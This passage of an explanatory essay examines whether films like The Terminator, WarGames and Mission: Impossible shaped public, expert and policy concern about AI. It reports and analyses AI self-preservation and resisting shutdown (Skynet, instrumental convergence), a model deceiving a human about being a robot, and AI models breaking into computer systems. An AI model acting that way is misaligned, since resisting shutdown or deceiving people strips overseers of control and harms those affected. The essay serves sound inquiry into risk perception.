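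AI had caused no comparable disaster. Yet Neri and Cozman found that Twitter users who connected AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts' public statements. The dates fit, since Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave their best-known warnings that October and December. No blockbuster about a dangerous AI opened in those months. *Interstellar* opened in November, but its robot TARS helps the crew, as WTOP notes in an Associated Press guide to AI films.

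Twitter data measure attention more directly than concern, and Twitter's users were not typical of the public. Neri and Cozman also say that tracing how the warnings spread from person to person would require another study. Hawking was a physicist and Musk is a businessman, so the term "expert" fits them only loosely. Nick Bostrom's book had set out the arguments in much more detail that July, so fame may have mattered as much as knowledge.

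The study does not rule out a secondary influence from films. Hawking told the BBC very little about how AI might end the human race, and readers who knew Skynet could fill in the details. According to the publisher's description of a later book by Neri, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, films, comics and television converge with public lectures. Neri and Cozman's data can suggest what set off the surge in attention, but they can't show whether it would have been as large if the public had never seen *The Terminator*.

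### Whether experts got their concern from films

Experts have presumably seen the same films as everyone else and, judging by Dillon's interviews, may know science fiction better than most people. If films were the main source of concern about AI, experts should be at least as concerned as the public.

Experts are generally less concerned about AI than the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, but saw lower risks and greater benefits. American surveys found a similar gap. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 56% of the public were highly concerned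 about job loss, compared with 25% of experts, although the two groups were about equally concerned that AI would spread inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of experts).

This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that anyone who watches enough films about killer robots becomes afraid of AI. Films could still affect the public, because experts may be able to discount a film that other people can't. Experts also earn their living from AI, which could make them more favourable to it regardless of what they watch or know. Most of these questions were about jobs, medicine and misinformation rather than superintelligence.

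Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of nearly 4,000 researchers were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with an apocalypse. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,778 researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. These results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still write about misinformation when asked an open question about concerns. These surveys took place before the break-ins of 2026, so they may understate how worried researchers are now.

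Experts who know the arguments about AI risk seem to be more concerned about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The term appears in technical papers but not in *The Terminator*, so the result is easier to explain if experts' concern comes from reading rather than films. However, self-selection is a problem here too, because an expert who was already worried, perhaps because of a film, would have more reason to read about safety.

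Expert concern is also more varied than public statements suggest. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter to call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation. *Why They're Worried (2023)* is based on interviews with experts who signed it. A few of them shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but many were much more worried about present problems. Counting signatures would therefore overstate how many experts feared extinction, whatever caused that fear.

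A better test would be to ask students about films and AI risk before they enter the field and again after they have studied it. Without that, the surveys show only that exposure to films is a poor predictor of which experts worry. For example, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it close to zero, though both surely know of the Terminator films.

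### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has described telling a private meeting that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressing that the remark was off the record. Less than two hours later, according to *Physics Today*, the *Daily Telegraph* had published it with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

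*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, explains why such pictures do harm. Skynet is malevolent, whereas nearly all serious writers on the subject worry about indifference. A superintelligent machine might feel nothing towards people and still use land, energy or materials they need, just as builders can pave over an anthill without disliking ants. Eden complains that critics often refute the film's plot and think they have refuted the scientific argument, and that some have even attributed film plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. The comparison with Skynet could also mislead people who take it seriously, because someone who expects a dangerous machine to be hostile may be reassured by a polite one.

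Other people think *The Terminator* is basically right about AI. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*. WTOP quotes the film's director, James Cameron, as saying in a 2023 interview, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

Skynet's motive is the best evidence for this view. In *Terminator 2*, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Almost any goal would give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't hate people, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. Eden himself cites a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro that describes self-preservation as a possible basic drive of AI systems. On this reading, the film's premise is close to the technical argument, and its mistakes are mostly in the war that follows. A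 machine far more intelligent than people would probably not send a lone assassin or leave enough survivors to form a resistance.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which part of the film audiences remember. People who remember that humans gave a machine control of nuclear weapons and couldn't switch it off have understood something relevant to superintelligence, while those who remember a metal skeleton with red eyes may not have. A survey could settle which memory is more common, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous.

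A third group thinks the concern itself comes from fiction. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter says that tales of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. Her first example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's televised story that GPT-4 hired a human to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading", given the transcripts of the experiment. On this view, storytellers give machines human desires because characters need motives, and audiences then see those desires in ambiguous behaviour by real machines.

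AI enthusiasts can also be accused of borrowing from science fiction. Hanna and Bender (2025), two critics of AI hype, devoted an episode of their podcast to how science fiction has influenced people who promote AI. If a fear of AI is suspect because it resembles *The Terminator*, then so is the hope that AI will give everyone a life of leisure, which resembles the Culture novels.

An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether a machine could become better than people at designing machines, regardless of whether he got the idea from mathematics or science fiction. Origins do matter when people treat agreement as evidence. Ten experts who reach the same conclusion through separate research provide better evidence than ten who took it from one film, because the second group should count as a single weak source.

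The behaviour of real AI systems is better evidence of danger than fiction is. A few months after Gefter's essay appeared in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken into real computer systems. Those incidents don't show that a superintelligent machine would exterminate anybody, but they did happen. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction and may be imitating it. If so, fiction would be one of the causes of the danger, and the danger would still be real.

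Some critics object that talk of science fiction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Reynolds quotes the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli, who thinks it perpetuates a "collective panic" while people neglect the actual risks. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against this, because headlines about catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about present harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich. But they tested headlines rather than films, and a politician with limited time may be easier to distract than someone answering a questionnaire.

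### Campaigners and film releases

Campaigners who were already worried about AI have used films to get attention. In July 2004, when *I, Robot* opened, the Singularity Institute launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". The film's robots obey Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people, but a central computer concludes that it must seize power to protect humanity from itself. The institute used the film's publicity to argue that rules like Asimov's would not make a real AI safe.

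The film can't have created the institute's concern, which predated it. There is also little sign that the campaign reached the general public. The steep rise in the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI didn't begin until 2009, and in Brewer and colleagues' 2020 survey hardly anyone thought first of *I, Robot* when asked about AI. The website may still have brought the institute a few researchers or donors, which could have mattered more to a tiny organisation than a small change in public opinion.

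The campaign against autonomous weapons had closer contact with governments. For *Rethinking the political science fiction nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. She wanted evidence about what political scientists call constitutive effects. A film has a constitutive effect when it gives people the ideas they use to understand a subject, as distinct from a causal effect, such as leading a diplomat to change her vote. For instance, people understand the phrase "killer robots" without explanation because almost everyone has seen one on screen.

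Carpenter cites two articles by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign. The first, from February 2014, praised the messages of the newly released *RoboCop*. The second, published that May, six days before the first United Nations meeting on the weapons, had a headline about science fiction becoming reality. On the meeting's opening day, a *Wall Street Journal* blog announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", an allusion to *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*.

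Human Rights Watch, where Wareham worked, had published its case against such weapons in November 2012, so the campaigners were using *RoboCop* to publicise a concern they already had. Interviews and observation can show how campaigners use films and what they think the films achieve, but are less useful for finding out whether the films work. Carpenter's 2013 survey and her later experiment with Kevin Young suggest that reminders of science fiction do little to change overall public opinion about these weapons. Diplomats may react differently, but they are harder to survey.

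### *WarGames* and Ronald Reagan

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into an American military computer, thinks he has found a game, and almost starts a nuclear war. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*, recounts how President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot while some members of Congress tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". The question set off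 a series of memos, studies and meetings that ended with a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives advances in microelectronics as the reason for a new policy. How much the film contributed depends on what officials were already doing.

| Date | Event |
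|---|---|
| April 1967 | The engineer Willis Ware warns that intruders could roam through computer networks |
| November 1977 | President Carter signs a directive on protecting government telecommunications |
| About 1980 | The screenwriters of *WarGames* consult Ware |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches the film |
| 8 June 1983 | He asks Vessey whether it could happen |
| September 1983 | Date of an apparent draft of the computer security directive |
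| November 1983 | Reagan signs NSDD-113, on the communications of senior officials |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

Vessey could answer within a week because he asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew how to break into communications systems. Specialists had understood the problem since at least 1967. Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, had pointed out that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could reach the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement.

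Ware also helped to make the film believable. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, weren't sure that a hacker could reach a military computer by telephone. Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. Through the film, Ware's warning reached the president 16 years after he first gave it.

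The draft appears to be the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a 12-page document in the CIA's archive. Officials may have written it quickly because the president had asked, or they may already have had much of the material. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications* describes Reagan's order on the communications of senior officials, which shows that his staff were also working on closely related dangers in the same months.

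Congress was moving in the same direction. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. But *WarGames* may also have influenced the subcommittee, whose chairman had shown a clip from it at a hearing in September 1983. One witness was a teenager from a group of Milwaukee hackers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. With real hackers in the news, the government would probably have produced a similar policy without the film, though perhaps later.

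Reagan's existing worries also affected how he responded. The Washington Times (2018) reports that *WarGames* weighed on his mind because he feared an accidental nuclear launch, and it links this fear to his support for missile defence. He had announced that programme in March 1983, before the film opened. In October he watched *The Day After* and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country needed a deterrent, which he already believed. The Reagan Library lists 19 films that he saw between mid-July and the end of 1982, and few of them are likely to have led to a directive.

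Most plausibly, *WarGames* brought a neglected problem to the attention of somebody who could order people to work on it. NSDD-145 then put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the country, which alarmed defenders of civil liberties in Congress. Kaplan says the issue vanished from high-level politics after that, until real intrusions revived it a dozen years later. The computer in *WarGames* is hardly a superintelligence, since it can't tell a game from a war, and the directive dealt with hackers rather than machines that act on their own.

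### *Mission: Impossible* and Joe Biden

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The Associated Press reported that day that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend, citing his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

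Reed didn't say that the film caused the order, and the dates make that unlikely. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months when the film opened on 12 July 2023. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, the White House announced safety commitments from seven companies and said that it was already developing an executive order.

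Reed also told the Associated Press about other things that had impressed the president, including fake images of himself and his dog and a demonstration of voice cloning. Those relate to the parts of the order about labelling AI-generated content. One clause does resemble the film. It defines powerful models to include those that could evade human control through deception, and in the film a rogue AI deceives the crew of a submarine and sinks it. But AI safety researchers had been discussing that danger for years, so the clause could have been included even without the film.

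The evidence is weaker than for *WarGames* because Kaplan describes a question Reagan asked and the work it led to, whereas Reed described only a reaction. Reed was also talking to a reporter on the day of the signing, when an anecdote about Tom Cruise was good publicity.

### Officials who use films to make a case

Officials also use films to persuade others, and the same film can support different policies. Reynolds gives two examples from 2016. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the difficulty of knowing what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. That difficulty is a reason for caution. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people. His question could easily become a reason to build such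 weapons first.

Reynolds worries that this language hides less dramatic ways AI is changing war, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. Science fiction can also hinder officials. General John Shanahan told Congress that people who had never used military AI thought of it as science fiction, and that he needed them to believe it was real. He saw the association with films as an obstacle to support for AI rather than a source of fear.

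Experts can sometimes alarm officials without the help of a film. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, other safety researchers there backed his account, which one of them, Joe Benton, called "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and found that the political response was faster and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier warnings.
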